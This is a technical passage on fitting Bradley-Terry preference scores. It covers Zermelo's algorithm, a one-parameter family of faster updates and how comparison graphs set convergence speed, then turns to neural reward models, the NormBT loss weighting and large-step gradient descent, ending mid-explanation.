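A quadratic majoriser for a score table couples the scores of all the items that have been compared, so each step requires solving a linear system with one equation per item. Zermelo's 1929 algorithm avoids this by updating each score from that item's own record with a single division. A family of updates published in 2022 is just as simple and often much faster, though some of its members converge only if the scores are updated one at a time. The speed of all these updates depends heavily on which pairs people compared.

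### Zermelo's update as a linearised logarithm

At the best fit, every item's expected number of wins equals its observed number $W_i$. In terms of the strengths $\pi_i=e^{r_i}$ and the comparison counts $m_{ij}$, this condition is

$$W_i=\sum_j m_{ij}\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j},\qquad\text{or}\qquad \pi_i=\frac{W_i}{\sum_j m_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)}.$$

The second form has $\pi_i$ on both sides, so Zermelo solved it by putting the current strengths into the right-hand side, taking the result as the new $\pi_i$, and repeating. If $E_i$ is the number of wins that the current scores predict for item $i$, the update multiplies the item's strength by $W_i/E_i$, which adds $\log(W_i/E_i)$ to its score. An item that won twice as often as predicted gains $\log2\approx0.69$.

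To see why this converges, write the loss of one comparison that $i$ won against $j$ as $-r_i+\log(\pi_i+\pi_j)$. Let $s$ be the current sum of the two strengths and $s'$ their sum after an update. A logarithm lies on or below each of its tangents, so

$$\log s'\le\log s+\frac{s'-s}{s}.$$

The logarithm had tied the two items together, but $s'$ is a plain sum, so in the bound they stand in separate terms. If $\delta_i$ is the change in item $i$'s score, adding up all comparisons shows that the loss rises by at most

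$$\sum_i\big[E_i(e^{\delta_i}-1)-W_i\delta_i\big].$$

This majoriser is a sum of one-variable functions, each with its minimum at $\delta_i=\log(W_i/E_i)$. Minimising it gives Zermelo's update for all items at once, and this update cannot increase the loss. Unlike the quadratic bounds, the majoriser is asymmetric, growing exponentially for large increases in a score but only linearly for large decreases. Vojnovic and colleagues credit Kenneth Lange and co-authors with identifying Zermelo's algorithm as an MM method in 2000. In 2004, David Hunter extended the account to ties, choices among more than two items and full rankings, and gave conditions for convergence.

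In the nine-to-one example, equal scores predict five wins each. The update multiplies the strengths by 9/5 and 1/5, so their ratio becomes 9 and the fit is exact after one step. Convergence can be slower in larger tables. Near the fit, the change in a score, $\log(W_i/E_i)$, is about $(W_i-E_i)/W_i$, which is the gradient divided by the number of wins. The curvature in that score alone is the sum of $p(1-p)$ over the item's comparisons. For an item that wins 90 of 100 comparisons, all at a predicted probability of 0.9, the curvature is 9, but the update divides the gradient by 90. If the other scores stayed fixed, the item's score would cover only a tenth of the remaining distance in each step.

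### A family of updates with one parameter

Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranges the same condition differently. His fast variant is

$$\pi_i\leftarrow\pi_i\,\frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,p_{ji}}{\sum_j w_{ji}\,p_{ij}},$$

where $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$ and $p_{ij}$ is the probability of such a win under the current strengths. The two sums are the opposing forces in the gradient. Every win pulls an item's score up with a force equal to the predicted probability of a defeat, and every defeat pulls it down with a force equal to the predicted probability of a win. Let $U_i$ be the total upward pull and $V_i$ the total downward pull. The variant changes the score by $\log(U_i/V_i)$.

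Zermelo's update has the same form with something added. Let $C_i$ be the sum, over the item's wins, of the probability that the model gave to winning. Then $W_i=U_i+C_i$ and $E_i=V_i+C_i$. The whole family is

$$r_i\leftarrow r_i+\log\frac{U_i+\alpha C_i}{V_i+\alpha C_i},\qquad\alpha\ge0,$$

with Zermelo's algorithm at $\alpha=1$ and the fast variant at $\alpha=0$. Adding the same amount to the top and bottom of a fraction brings it closer to 1, so a larger $\alpha$ means a shorter step in the same direction.

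The parameter also changes what happens to an item that has never lost. With $\alpha=0$, its score becomes infinite in a single step because there are no losses to hold it down. With Zermelo's algorithm, the score grows toward infinity but stays finite at every step, so the algorithm can appear to be converging slowly when no finite fit exists.

Newman's convergence proof linearises logarithms again, but for one score at a time. With $\alpha=0$, a change of $\delta$ in item $i$'s score alone raises the loss by at most

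$$U_i(e^{-\delta}-1)+V_i(e^{\delta}-1).$$

At $\delta=\log(U_i/V_i)$ this expression is zero, so the update cannot increase the loss, and because the inequalities are strict, the loss decreases unless the score is unchanged. The bound reaches its minimum at half this step, $\tfrac12\log(U_i/V_i)$. The update continues past the minimum until the bound returns to its starting value. This gives long steps but leaves no slack for the other scores to change at the same time. A similar proof covers every $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, and values above 1 need a longer argument.

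The update also works for choices among several options. Yeung, Kaiser and Radicchi (2025), in *Efficient inference of rankings from multi-body comparisons*, derive it for full rankings and for the softmax choice model. In the softmax model, $U_i$ is the sum of the predicted probabilities of the other options over the menus from which people chose $i$, and $V_i$ is the sum of the predicted probabilities of $i$ over the menus from which they chose something else.

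### One score at a time, or all together

A program can update the scores sequentially, using the new values of scores it has already updated, or simultaneously, using only the old values. With $\alpha=0$, whether the nine-to-one example converges depends on this choice.

The first response won nine times and the second once. The factor $1/(\pi_1+\pi_2)$ cancels, and the two updates become

$$\pi_1\leftarrow 9\,\pi_2,\qquad \pi_2\leftarrow\frac{\pi_1}{9}.$$

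Carried out in turn, the first makes the ratio of the strengths 9 and the second leaves it there. The problem is solved after one update, from any starting point. Carried out together, they turn a ratio of $r$ into

$$\frac{9\,\pi_2}{\pi_1/9}=\frac{81}{r}.$$

Starting from equal strengths, the ratio alternates forever between 1 and 81. Each step reflects the reward gap across $\log 9$, so the gap alternates between 0 and 4.39. Each response's reward moves far enough to correct the whole gap by itself, so moving both corrects it twice. If both moved half as far, to the minimum of the bound for each, the gap would reach $\log 9$ in one step.

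Zermelo's update shows the opposite pattern here. Simultaneous updates solve the example in one pass, while sequential updates starting from equal strengths give ratios of 6.43, 8.70 and 8.97. Each sequential pass reduces the error to about 9 percent of its previous size, so updating sequentially loses little.

The oscillation can also occur with more than two items whenever the comparison graph is bipartite, meaning that the items fall into two groups and every comparison is between an item from each. Students answering test questions form such a graph, and so do preference data that always pair a response from one language model with a response from another. If every score in one group is too high relative to the other group by the same amount, each group moves by roughly the whole error, so the error changes sign. Yeung and colleagues update sequentially to reduce the chance of such a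 cycle. They describe cycles as relatively rare and say that sequential and simultaneous updates typically reach the same solution, which is too optimistic for $\alpha=0$ on bipartite data.

### What the 2026 analysis proves

Han, Lu and Xu (2026), in *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model*, work out the convergence factor of every member of the family. They assume that a finite fit exists. Written in terms of scores, a simultaneous step near the fit turns the errors $e$ into

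$$(I-S^{-1}H)\,e,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at the fit and $S$ is a diagonal matrix with entries $V_i+\alpha C_i$. Some of their theorems hold for any such data. Others assume exact data, in which each pair's record equals the model's prediction, as nine wins in ten do at a gap of $\log9$.

With exact data, $V_i$ is the curvature in item $i$'s own score. Near the fit, the update with $\alpha=0$ is then a Newton step for one score with the others held fixed, and a positive $\alpha$ shortens the step. This explains the gain over Zermelo's algorithm. If all of an item's comparisons have a win probability of $p$, Zermelo's divisor is larger by a factor of $1/(1-p)$, which is 2 for even matches and 10 for an item that wins nine times in ten.

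For simultaneous updates, the convergence factor is below 1 whenever $\alpha\ge1$, but it can exceed 1 for smaller $\alpha$, and the scores then move away from the fit. With exact data, the factor either rises steadily with $\alpha$ or falls and then rises, so the best $\alpha$ may be zero or positive. On a bipartite graph, the factor equals 1 at $\alpha=0$, and the scores oscillate as in the nine-to-one example. The best choice for that example is $\alpha=1$, which makes the factor zero.

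For sequential updates, the factor is below 1 for every $\alpha\ge0$, even if the data are not exact. The proof that $\alpha=0$ is the fastest choice, however, requires exact data, a bipartite graph, and an order that updates one whole group before the other. Members of a group are never compared with each other, so a program can still update each group in parallel. In other graphs, the relevant matrix can have complex eigenvalues, and Han and colleagues prove only that the eigenvalues lie in a disc that shrinks towards 1 as $\alpha$ grows. This suggests slower convergence but does not prove it.

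Real data are never exact, so the paper also proves that the factors approach their exact-data values as the number of comparisons per compared pair grows. A second result lets the number of items grow instead, in a random graph with two communities. It requires that strength ratios stay bounded and that each of the $n$ items be compared with at least slightly more than $(\log n)^3$ others. This result covers the factor for simultaneous updates. For sequential updates, the matrices come close, but it remains open whether the factors must too.

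### Simulated tables, monkeys, tennis players and students

Han and colleagues simulated tables of 500 items with three kinds of comparison graph. In the homogeneous graph, any two items had a 5 percent chance of being compared. In the clustered graph, the chance was 10 percent within each of two communities and 1 percent across them. In the near-bipartite graph, it was 1 percent within and 10 percent across. The convergence factors below are for 100 comparisons per pair and a typical spread of 0.5 in the true scores.

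| Comparison graph | Zermelo, simultaneous | Zermelo, sequential | $\alpha=0$, simultaneous | $\alpha=0$, sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous | 0.850 | 0.849 | 0.376 | 0.149 |
| Clustered | 0.927 | 0.910 | 0.837 | 0.707 |
| Near-bipartite | 0.838 | 0.836 | 0.829 | 0.128 |

On the homogeneous graph, Zermelo's algorithm needs about 14 passes for each decimal digit of accuracy, while the sequential version with $\alpha=0$ needs 1.2. The order of updates hardly affects how fast Zermelo's algorithm converges. With $\alpha=0$ on the near-bipartite graph, however, the order determines whether the iteration makes almost no improvement or converges the fastest of any in the table.

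The spread of the scores also affects how much setting $\alpha=0$ speeds up the fit. The speed near the fit depends on the gap between the convergence factor and 1. With simultaneous updates, setting $\alpha=0$ doubled this gap on the homogeneous graph when the scores were close together and more than quadrupled it at the larger spread. Zermelo's steps are shortest for the strongest items, which have the highest win shares.

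The simultaneous version with $\alpha=0$ failed in two further tests. On a fully bipartite graph, it did not converge, while sequential updates were about 17 times as fast as Zermelo's algorithm when each group was updated in turn and 7 times as fast in a random order. With the random order, the factor no longer rose steadily with $\alpha$, so the theorem's restriction on order is necessary. In the other test, each of 20 items in a ring always beat the next one. Such a record almost never arises under Bradley-Terry, although a finite fit exists. The simultaneous version had a factor above 1, while the sequential version still converged.

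The three real datasets resemble the three simulated graphs. Fang and colleagues show similar graphs in their survey, with monkeys in one well-connected group, tennis players clustered by era, and students matched with questions.

| Dataset | Items | Comparisons | Sequential factor divided by simultaneous factor, $\alpha=0$ | The same for Zermelo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contests between vervet monkeys | 64 | 11,632 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
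| Men's professional tennis, 1980–2024 | 1,803 | 136,935 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Online mathematics exercises | 1,545 | not stated here | 0.56 | 1.00 |

On each dataset, Han and colleagues also predicted the factors from the fitted model, as if the data were exact. The predicted and observed curves nearly coincide, even though the win counts differ from the model's expected counts by 9 to 19 percent overall. This is good evidence that the exact-data theory is useful in practice, at least for data that Bradley-Terry fits reasonably well.

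Newman reports that, with sequential updates, $\alpha=0$ converged faster than Zermelo's algorithm on every dataset he tried, in some cases by a factor of more than a hundred. Each pass takes about the same work, so there is little reason to prefer Zermelo's algorithm for sequential updates. For simultaneous updates, Zermelo's algorithm is the safe choice. Neither the choice of $\alpha$ nor the update order can fix the sparse comparisons in the tennis data, where players from different decades seldom met and their relative strength has to be inferred through a few players with long careers.

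### How the comparison graph sets the speed

Algebraic connectivity measures how hard it is to split a graph in two. It is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian, or equivalently

$$a=\min_v\sum_{i<j}m_{ij}(v_i-v_j)^2,$$

where $v$ ranges over vectors of length 1 whose entries sum to zero. If the graph is disconnected, $v$ can take one value on each piece, and $a=0$. If only a few comparisons join two large groups, $v$ can be nearly constant on each group, and $a$ is small.

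Vojnovic and colleagues use this number to bound the speed of gradient descent and of Zermelo's method. Let $d$ be the number of comparisons that involve the busiest item, and suppose that all scores stay between $-\omega$ and $\omega$. The curvature is then at most $d/2$ in every direction, and at least $c_\omega a$ in every direction that changes a gap, with $c_\omega=1/(e^\omega+e^{-\omega})^2$. Gradient descent with step length $2/d$ lowers the loss by at least $\|g\|^2/d$, where $g$ is the gradient. The lower curvature bound guarantees that $\|g\|^2$ is at least $2c_\omega a$ times the excess loss, the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. Each step therefore removes at least a fraction

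$$2c_\omega\frac ad$$

of the excess loss. For Zermelo's method, they show that the majoriser exceeds the loss by at most a quadratic with curvature $\tfrac12e^{2\omega}d$. The guaranteed fraction is then smaller by a factor of $1+e^{2\omega}$. Both methods need a number of steps proportional to $d/a$ for each digit, with a constant that grows with the reward gaps.

Suppose people compare 20 items under two designs. In the first, they compare every pair ten times. In the second, the items form two clusters of ten. People compare every pair within a cluster ten times, but they compare only one pair across the clusters, also ten times. In both designs, each item wins five of the ten comparisons in every pair compared, so all the best-fitting scores are equal.

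| | Every pair compared | Two clusters, one link |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons of the busiest item, $d$ | 190 | 100 |
| Algebraic connectivity, $a$ | 200 | 1.69 |
| Ratio $d/a$ | 0.95 | 59 |
| Steps per digit, gradient descent | 3.1 | 271 |
| Steps per digit, Zermelo, simultaneous | 3.1 | 246 |
| Steps per digit, $\alpha=0$, sequential | 1.1 | 61 |

(The last row goes through one cluster and then the other, with the two linked items next to each other.) The scores within each cluster settle quickly. The offset between the clusters takes hundreds of steps to settle, because it directly affects the gradients of only the two linked items, and the other nine move only in response to them.

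Collecting ten times as many comparisons of the same pairs would not reduce the number of steps, since $d$ and $a$ would grow by the same factor. Linking every item to one counterpart in the other cluster, again with ten comparisons per link, raises $a$ to 20 and reduces $d/a$ to 5. Gradient descent then needs about 22 steps per digit instead of 271, and the new links require only 90 extra comparisons. They also make the fitted offset between the clusters more precise, because only one compared pair connected the clusters before.

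The ratio $d/a$ is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting running times. Vojnovic and colleagues tested Zermelo's method on three samples of about 250 animated images each, which people had compared for amusement, contempt or happiness. The ratios were 22, 49 and 17, and the method took 145, 130 and 216 steps to meet the same stopping rule, so the sample with the lowest, and so best, ratio took the most steps. The bound can be far from tight because it allows for the worst arrangement of scores and treats every item as if it were compared as often as the busiest one.

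Newton's method divides by the curvature in every direction, so a weak link doesn't slow it. Newman notes that it is typically the fastest approach for small tables, but that the work per step grows with the cube of the number of items. The work per pass of his own method is proportional to the number of comparisons.

Spectral methods lie in between. At the best fit, the strengths satisfy

$$\sum_j\frac{w_{ij}}{\pi_i+\pi_j}\,\pi_j=\pi_i\sum_j\frac{w_{ji}}{\pi_i+\pi_j}.$$

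One can read this as a flow from losers to winners that balances at every item. The update with $\alpha=0$ solves each balance equation separately. Iterative Luce spectral ranking, as described by Fang and colleagues, fixes the rates $w_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)$, solves all the equations together for the strengths, and then recomputes the rates. It converges to the maximum-likelihood fit. With exact data, errors in the rates cancel to first order, so its convergence factor is zero for any graph. Each step requires solving a linear system or running an inner iteration.

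### Why a weak prior can slow the fit

A prior guarantees a finite fit, but it can make Zermelo's method far slower than no prior at all. Vojnovic and colleagues study a Gamma prior on the strengths. When its most likely strength is 1, it adds the penalty

$$\beta\sum_i(e^{r_i}-r_i)$$

to the loss, and a small $\beta$ means a weak prior. The update becomes

$$\pi_i\leftarrow\frac{\beta+W_i}{\beta+\sum_jm_{ij}/(\pi_i+\pi_j)}.$$

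Shifting all the scores by the same amount doesn't change the likelihood of the comparisons. Without a prior, every shift is equally good, and the algorithm can stop as soon as the gaps between scores are right. With a prior, one shift is best, but only the penalty's tiny curvature moves the scores towards it, while the much larger curvature from the comparisons still determines the step size.

In the nine-to-one example with $\beta=0.01$, the ratio of the strengths reaches its final value of 8.92 after one step, so the preference probabilities don't change after that. At the best fit the two strengths must also add up to 2. If both start at 10, their total falls from 20 to 19.65 in the first step, and it takes more than 2,200 steps to come within 1 percent of 2.

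The general bound on the number of steps per digit is proportional to $1+d/\beta$, and the two-item case shows that the number of steps can actually depend on $\beta$ in this way. The speed therefore jumps at $\beta=0$. An extremely weak prior barely changes the fitted gaps but can multiply the number of steps.

To fix this, Vojnovic and colleagues rescale the strengths after each update so that they add up to the number of items $n$. Multiplying all strengths by $c$ leaves the likelihood unchanged and changes the penalty by $\beta\big((c-1)\sum_i\pi_i-n\log c\big)$, which is smallest at $c=n/\sum_i\pi_i$. The rescaling therefore uses the best $c$ exactly, never raises the penalised loss and takes one addition per item. With it, the bound on the number of steps becomes proportional to the smaller of $d/a$ and $d/\beta$.

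| Dataset | No prior | $\beta=0.01$, plain | $\beta=0.01$, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images, amusement (sample) | 145 | 854 | 125 |
| Images, happiness (sample) | 216 | 1,234 | 146 |
| Motor-race rankings | 11 | 695 | 11 |
| Chess (sample) | 121 | 122 | 117 |
| Images, amusement (all) | no finite fit | 572 | 509 |
| Chess (all) | no finite fit | 2,217 | 2,291 |

With a stricter stopping rule and $\beta=0.1$, fitting the race rankings took 5,544 steps without rescaling and 21 with it. Rescaling barely speeds up the fit on the full image and chess datasets, whose comparison graphs are disconnected. Each separate piece has its own undetermined shift, and a single rescaling corrects only the overall shift. By the same argument, one could rescale each piece so that its strengths add up to its number of items, which would matter for data made of many separate prompts.

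The rescaling has to suit the prior. When Vojnovic and colleagues made the strengths add up to 1 instead of $n$, the penalised loss sometimes rose, and with $\beta=10$ the method failed to converge on any of the three image samples. Yeung and colleagues use a logistic prior, which amounts to giving each item one win and one defeat against an imaginary opponent with a score of zero. They also found that the method converged faster when they normalised the strengths after every pass, making their product 1. But at the best fit under that prior, the items' average probability of beating the imaginary opponent is one half, and the product of their strengths need not be 1. Their normalisation can therefore shift the result slightly away from the best fit.

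## Neural reward models: which guarantees survive

When a neural network computes the rewards, the pairwise loss is still convex in the reward gap, but the gap is no longer linear in the network's weights. Most guarantees about the search for the best weights are therefore lost, though guarantees about the rewards themselves still hold.

### The chain rule splits the Hessian

Let $\Delta(\theta)$ be the gap for one comparison as a function of all the weights, and let $p=\sigma(\Delta)$. The gradient of the loss is $-(1-p)\nabla\Delta$. Differentiating again with the product rule gives

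$$\nabla^2\ell=\underbrace{p(1-p)\,\nabla\Delta\,\nabla\Delta^\top}_{\text{Gauss-Newton part}}\;-\;\underbrace{(1-p)\,\nabla^2\Delta}_{\text{network part}}.$$

The Gauss-Newton part is the Hessian of a linear reward whose feature difference is $\nabla\Delta$. It is positive semidefinite and at most $\tfrac14\nabla\Delta\nabla\Delta^\top$. This bound changes with the weights, so it can't serve as a fixed matrix for every step. The network part comes from the curvature of the gap $\Delta$. It can add positive or negative curvature, and the likelihood doesn't limit its size.

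In a least-squares fit, the network part shrinks to zero as the errors do, while the Gauss-Newton weight stays constant. With the pairwise loss, the ratio of the network part's weight to the Gauss-Newton weight is $1/p$ in magnitude. This ratio approaches 1 on a pair that the network ranks correctly with confidence, so both weights shrink at the same rate. Conflicting labels, however, make the network part cancel. In the nine-to-one example, its total weight is $L'(\Delta)$, which is zero at a gap of $\log 9$.

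A network with two weights shows what goes wrong. The first layer multiplies a feature difference of 1 by $a$, and the second multiplies the result by $b$, so the gap is $ab$. For the nine-to-one record the Hessian is

$$H=L''(ab)\begin{pmatrix}b^2&ab\\ab&a^2\end{pmatrix}+L'(ab)\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

At $a=b=0$ the gradient is zero and $L'=-4$, so the Hessian's eigenvalues are 4 and −4 and the point is a saddle. The surface is therefore not convex, and a zero gradient no longer proves that the fit is the best one.

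The upper bound on the curvature also fails. All weights with $ab=\log9$ fit equally well, and the largest curvature at such a fit is $0.9(a^2+b^2)$, which is about 4 when $a=b$ and about 90 when $a=10$. Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if its step size is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. The limit is therefore 0.51 when $a=b$ and 0.022 when $a=10$, although the rewards are identical.

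Descent is also no longer guaranteed. From $a=b=0.1$, the shortest step that minimises the majoriser built from $\tfrac14\nabla\Delta\nabla\Delta^\top$ for each of the ten comparisons moves both weights to 8.05. This raises the gap to about 65 and the loss from 6.89 to about 65. If the reward were linear, the step would raise the gap by 1.59.

| Guarantee | In the rewards themselves | Final linear layer, features frozen | All weights |
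|---|---|---|---|
| The loss is convex | yes | yes | no |
| A fixed matrix bounds the curvature | yes | yes | no |
| Every majorisation step lowers the loss | yes | yes | no |
| A zero gradient means a best fit | yes | yes | no |
| A short enough gradient step lowers the loss | yes, with a known length | yes, with a known length | yes, but the safe length is unknown |

The guarantees in the middle column hold because the gap is linear in the final layer's weights. They also apply during full training to steps that change only the final layer, since the problem is convex while the other layers are fixed.

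A statistical guarantee survives in a weaker form. In *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of their 2024 paper, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) bound the error in the predicted preference probabilities for a multilayer network on fixed embeddings. They call it unrealistic to assume that training finds the global minimum, so the theorem requires only that the final loss be close to that minimum. The theorem doesn't cover how gradient descent would reach such a loss. The bound also shrinks slowly with more data when embeddings are long. Its exponent is $s/(s+d)$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $s$ measures how regular the true reward is. With $s=20$ and $d=4{,}096$, doubling the data reduces the main term by 0.3 percent, before logarithmic factors.

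### Distant pairs pull hardest

The gradient of one comparison has length $(1-p)\|\nabla\Delta\|$, the prediction error times the gap's sensitivity to the weights. For the final layer, $\nabla\Delta$ equals $h_w-h_l$, the difference between the network's representations of the preferred and the other response. If these representations are 10 apart and the model already ranks the pair correctly with $p=0.9$, the final-layer gradient has length 1. This is larger than the gradient of length 0.7 from a pair that is 1 apart and ranked wrongly, with $p=0.3$.

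*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2026) studies this imbalance and proposes a correction called NormBT. One of its examples is a pair of short Go programs for finding a number's largest prime factor. The programs differ by one letter, which makes one of them test the wrong variable. The correct program is clearly better to a person, but the network represents the two almost identically.

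For the layers below the final one, they bound the gradient by a multiple of the representation distance. This assumes that responses with similar representations also have similar derivatives with respect to the weights, which need not hold. Even if it did, an upper bound would not show that the gradient grows with distance. Their measurements are more persuasive. The correlation between $\|\nabla\Delta\|$ and the distance was 0.93 for gemma-2b-it, and for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct it rose from 0.68 at the start of training to 0.93 later. Among pairs with nearly equal prediction errors, gradients grew with distance.

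NormBT multiplies the loss of each pair by

$$\tilde w=\frac{\mu_t}{\|h_w-h_l\|+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The running mean distance $\mu_t$ keeps 90 percent of its old value after each batch and takes 10 percent from the batch's own mean. Training treats the weight as a constant, so the network gains nothing by changing the distance to alter it. The distances come from the ordinary forward pass and cost almost nothing to compute.

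The weight also partly evens out the curvature. In the final layer, a pair's curvature is at most $\tfrac14\|h_w-h_l\|^2$ under the plain loss and at most about $\tfrac14\mu_t\|h_w-h_l\|$ under NormBT. If the features in one pair are ten times as far apart as those in another, its maximum curvature is therefore ten times as large under NormBT, instead of a hundred times. The weighting also moves the minimum, unlike a change in step length. If the features are fixed and the reward model can represent the true preferences exactly, the weighted fit still converges to those preferences with enough data, because the weights do not depend on the labels. Otherwise, it favours accuracy on pairs whose features are close together.

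Xie and colleagues trained both models on two datasets of 80,000 comparisons, a random subset of Unified-Feedback and the curated Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2. They tested the models on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses in four categories. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when NormBT replaces the plain pairwise loss.

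| Model and data | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-2b-it, Unified-Feedback | +0.56 | −0.55 | 0.00 | +5.30 | +1.32 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Unified-Feedback | +1.40 | −0.11 | +2.50 | +5.23 | +2.26 |
| gemma-2b-it, Skywork | +2.52 | +0.10 | +0.07 | +3.25 | +1.49 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Skywork | −2.23 | +0.44 | −1.08 | +7.55 | +1.17 |

(For Llama on Unified-Feedback the paper prints a baseline average of 75.24, which would make the gain 1.72, but the four category scores average 74.70.)

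Most of NormBT's gain was in Reasoning, the category with the smallest distances and gradients, as the explanation predicts. Chat-Hard hardly changed. With five random seeds on 40,000 comparisons, the gain was 5.16 ± 2.13 points in Reasoning and 1.46 ± 0.61 on average, so it is unlikely to be due to chance in a single run. NormBT also did better when the reward model was used to pick the best of up to 402 responses, as judged by a larger reward model.

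The comparison with other losses also tests margins, using the ratings in Unified-Feedback. On gemma-2b-it, the plain loss averaged 72.25 and NormBT averaged 73.57. One variant subtracts the difference in ratings from the reward gap, so that clearly better responses need a larger gap, and it averaged 71.23. Another multiplies the loss by that difference and averaged 72.53. Label smoothing, which treats each label as slightly uncertain, scored 69.95. It weakens every gradient, which hurts the pairs whose gradients are already weak. Adding NormBT to label smoothing raised the score to 73.46.

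Some of the ablations are harder to interpret. Without the running mean, NormBT scored 67.78, well below the plain loss. Dividing by the raw distance also changes the overall step length, so the low score may reflect the learning rate more than the balance between pairs. The printed scores for layer normalisation and for clipping gradients at 3.0 are identical in all four categories, which suggests a copying error.

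In *When Distance Distracts* (ICML 2026), Xie and colleagues acknowledge that NormBT does slightly worse on distant pairs, and warn that pairs with noisy or near-duplicate responses may need separate handling because NormBT gives them more weight. They analyse the size of gradients but not their direction, and did not use the reward models in reinforcement learning. They also trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), whereas many recipes use AdamW, which rescales each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients. AdamW does this after summing the gradients of a batch, so distant pairs would still dominate the sum, but the size of NormBT's benefit could differ.

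### When every label can be fitted

A large network can often fit all its training labels, and gradient descent then faces the same situation as a linear reward on separable data. For a single pair with one recorded win, a step of length $\eta$ adds $\eta(1-p)$ to the gap. Once the gap is large, this is about $\eta e^{-\Delta}$, so $e^{\Delta}$ grows by about $\eta$ per step and

$$\Delta_t\approx\log(\eta t),\qquad \ell\approx\ell''\approx\frac1{\eta t}.$$

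With a step length of 1, the gap reaches 5 after about 150 steps and 10 after about 22,000. Rewards keep growing while both slope and curvature shrink. The curvature at the end of training therefore depends on when training stopped.

For a linear reward with several features, the direction of the weights also converges to the maximum-margin direction. This is the weight vector of length 1 that makes the smallest gap in the data as large as possible. That smallest gap is the margin, $\gamma$.

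A prior can stop this growth. In the loss of Hong and colleagues, the penalty's gradient with respect to the gap has a magnitude of about $\lambda\beta_0/(\tau(1-\mu))$ as the predicted probability $\mu$ approaches 1, where $\tau$ is the concentration, and it acts to shrink the gap. With $\lambda=\beta_0=1$ and $\tau=3$, this magnitude is about 33 at $\mu=0.99$, while the ordinary pairwise loss has a gradient of magnitude 0.01 in the opposite direction. In a neural network, the penalty's gradient still reaches the weights through the chain rule, but a unique finite optimum in the weights is no longer guaranteed.

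### Steps that lengthen as the curvature falls

On separable data a constant step length is wasteful, because the curvature that limited it at the start soon disappears. Kale, Marion and colleagues (2026), in *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression*, start from an inequality that makes this precise. If no feature difference is longer than 1, the largest curvature of the mean loss $L$ satisfies

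$$\lambda_{\max}(H)\le\min\{\tfrac14,\,L\},$$

since $p(1-p)\le1-p\le-\log p$ for every comparison. They show that a step of length at most $1/L$ never raises the loss. For a single pair that is far along, such a step adds about one unit to the gap, like a full Newton step, but without computing a Hessian.

Earlier methods adjusted the step to the current loss. Kale and colleagues instead fix the whole schedule in advance. Starting from zero weights, with $S_t$ equal to $\gamma^2$ times the sum of all steps up to $t$, they set $\eta_0=1/\log2$ and then

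$$\eta_t=\frac{S_{t-1}}{2\max\{2,\log^2S_{t-1}\}}.$$

The paper proves that the loss never rises and is at most $Ct^{2/3}e^{-ct^{1/3}}$, where $C$ and $c$ depend on the margin and the starting point. This bound shrinks more slowly than the word "exponential" in the title suggests. At an exponential rate, doubling the number of correct digits takes twice as many steps, but here it takes roughly eight times as many.

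The schedule also starts slowly when the margin is small. With $\gamma=0.1$, its total step length exceeds that of a constant step of 1 only after about 14,000 steps. Setting the schedule also requires knowing the margin, which is unknown before the data have been separated.

For SGD with one random comparison per step, the step length is the smaller of $1/\varepsilon$ and 1 divided by that comparison's loss. The expected number of steps until the mean loss reaches $\varepsilon$ is at most

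$$\frac{2n}{\gamma^2}\log^2\frac{4n}{\varepsilon}$$

for $n$ comparisons. With $n=80{,}000$, $\gamma=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, this allows about 4.8 billion steps, or 60,000 passes through the data. The experiments used synthetic data and 50 images of handwritten digits, so they don't show how loose the bound is at the scale of a preference dataset.

### Steps that are too long at first

Other results use a constant step that is far longer than the curvature allows. The loss then oscillates before it starts to fall steadily. According to *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* (2026), Wu and colleagues showed in 2024 that a step length proportional to the planned number of steps $T$ reduces the loss to order $1/T^2$, up to logarithmic factors. The classical guarantee for short steps is $1/T$.

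The oscillation has to end because each swing pushes the weights further along the maximum-margin direction. *Tight Bounds for Logistic Regression with Large Stepsize Gradient Descent* (2026) quantifies this for two features. After the first step, the component of the weights in that direction is at least $\gamma\eta/2$. Each oscillation multiplies it by at least $1+\gamma^2$, and no oscillation can occur once it exceeds $\eta/\gamma$. The number of oscillations is therefore at most about

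$$\frac{\log(2/\gamma^2)}{\log(1+\gamma^2)},$$

whatever the step length. That is about 10 for a margin of 0.5 and about 530 for a margin of 0.1.

Two papers from October 2026 extend such results to any number of features. Gong and Li (2026), in *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression*, prove that gradient descent with a step size of $1/\varepsilon$ reaches a loss of $\varepsilon$ in a number of steps that grows only as a power of $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, with an exponent that depends on the margin and the rank of the data. *Gradient descent reaches arbitrary accuracy in a fixed number of large steps* shows that, for multiclass logistic regression, a fixed number of steps is enough to reach any target loss if the step size is large enough.

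These rates are possible because scaling up the weights is enough to shrink the loss on separable data, and a very long step does much of that scaling. For a single pair starting from zero, one step with a step size of 1,000 produces a gap of 500 and a loss of about $e^{-500}$. A reward model's gaps should express odds, so a vanishing training loss is a poor measure of its success.

Separability is also essential. In the nine-to-one example, the mean loss has curvature 0.09 at the best fit, so gradient descent cannot converge to that fit with a constant step size larger than about 22.

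Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, explain how oscillations reduce the curvature that causes them. They begin with a toy loss, $e^{-x}y^2$. Its curvature across the valley, in the $y$ direction, is $2e^{-x}$, which falls as $x$ increases. With a step length of 2, the iteration is unstable in that direction while the curvature exceeds 1. Starting from $x=0$ and $y=0.1$, gradient descent proceeds as follows.

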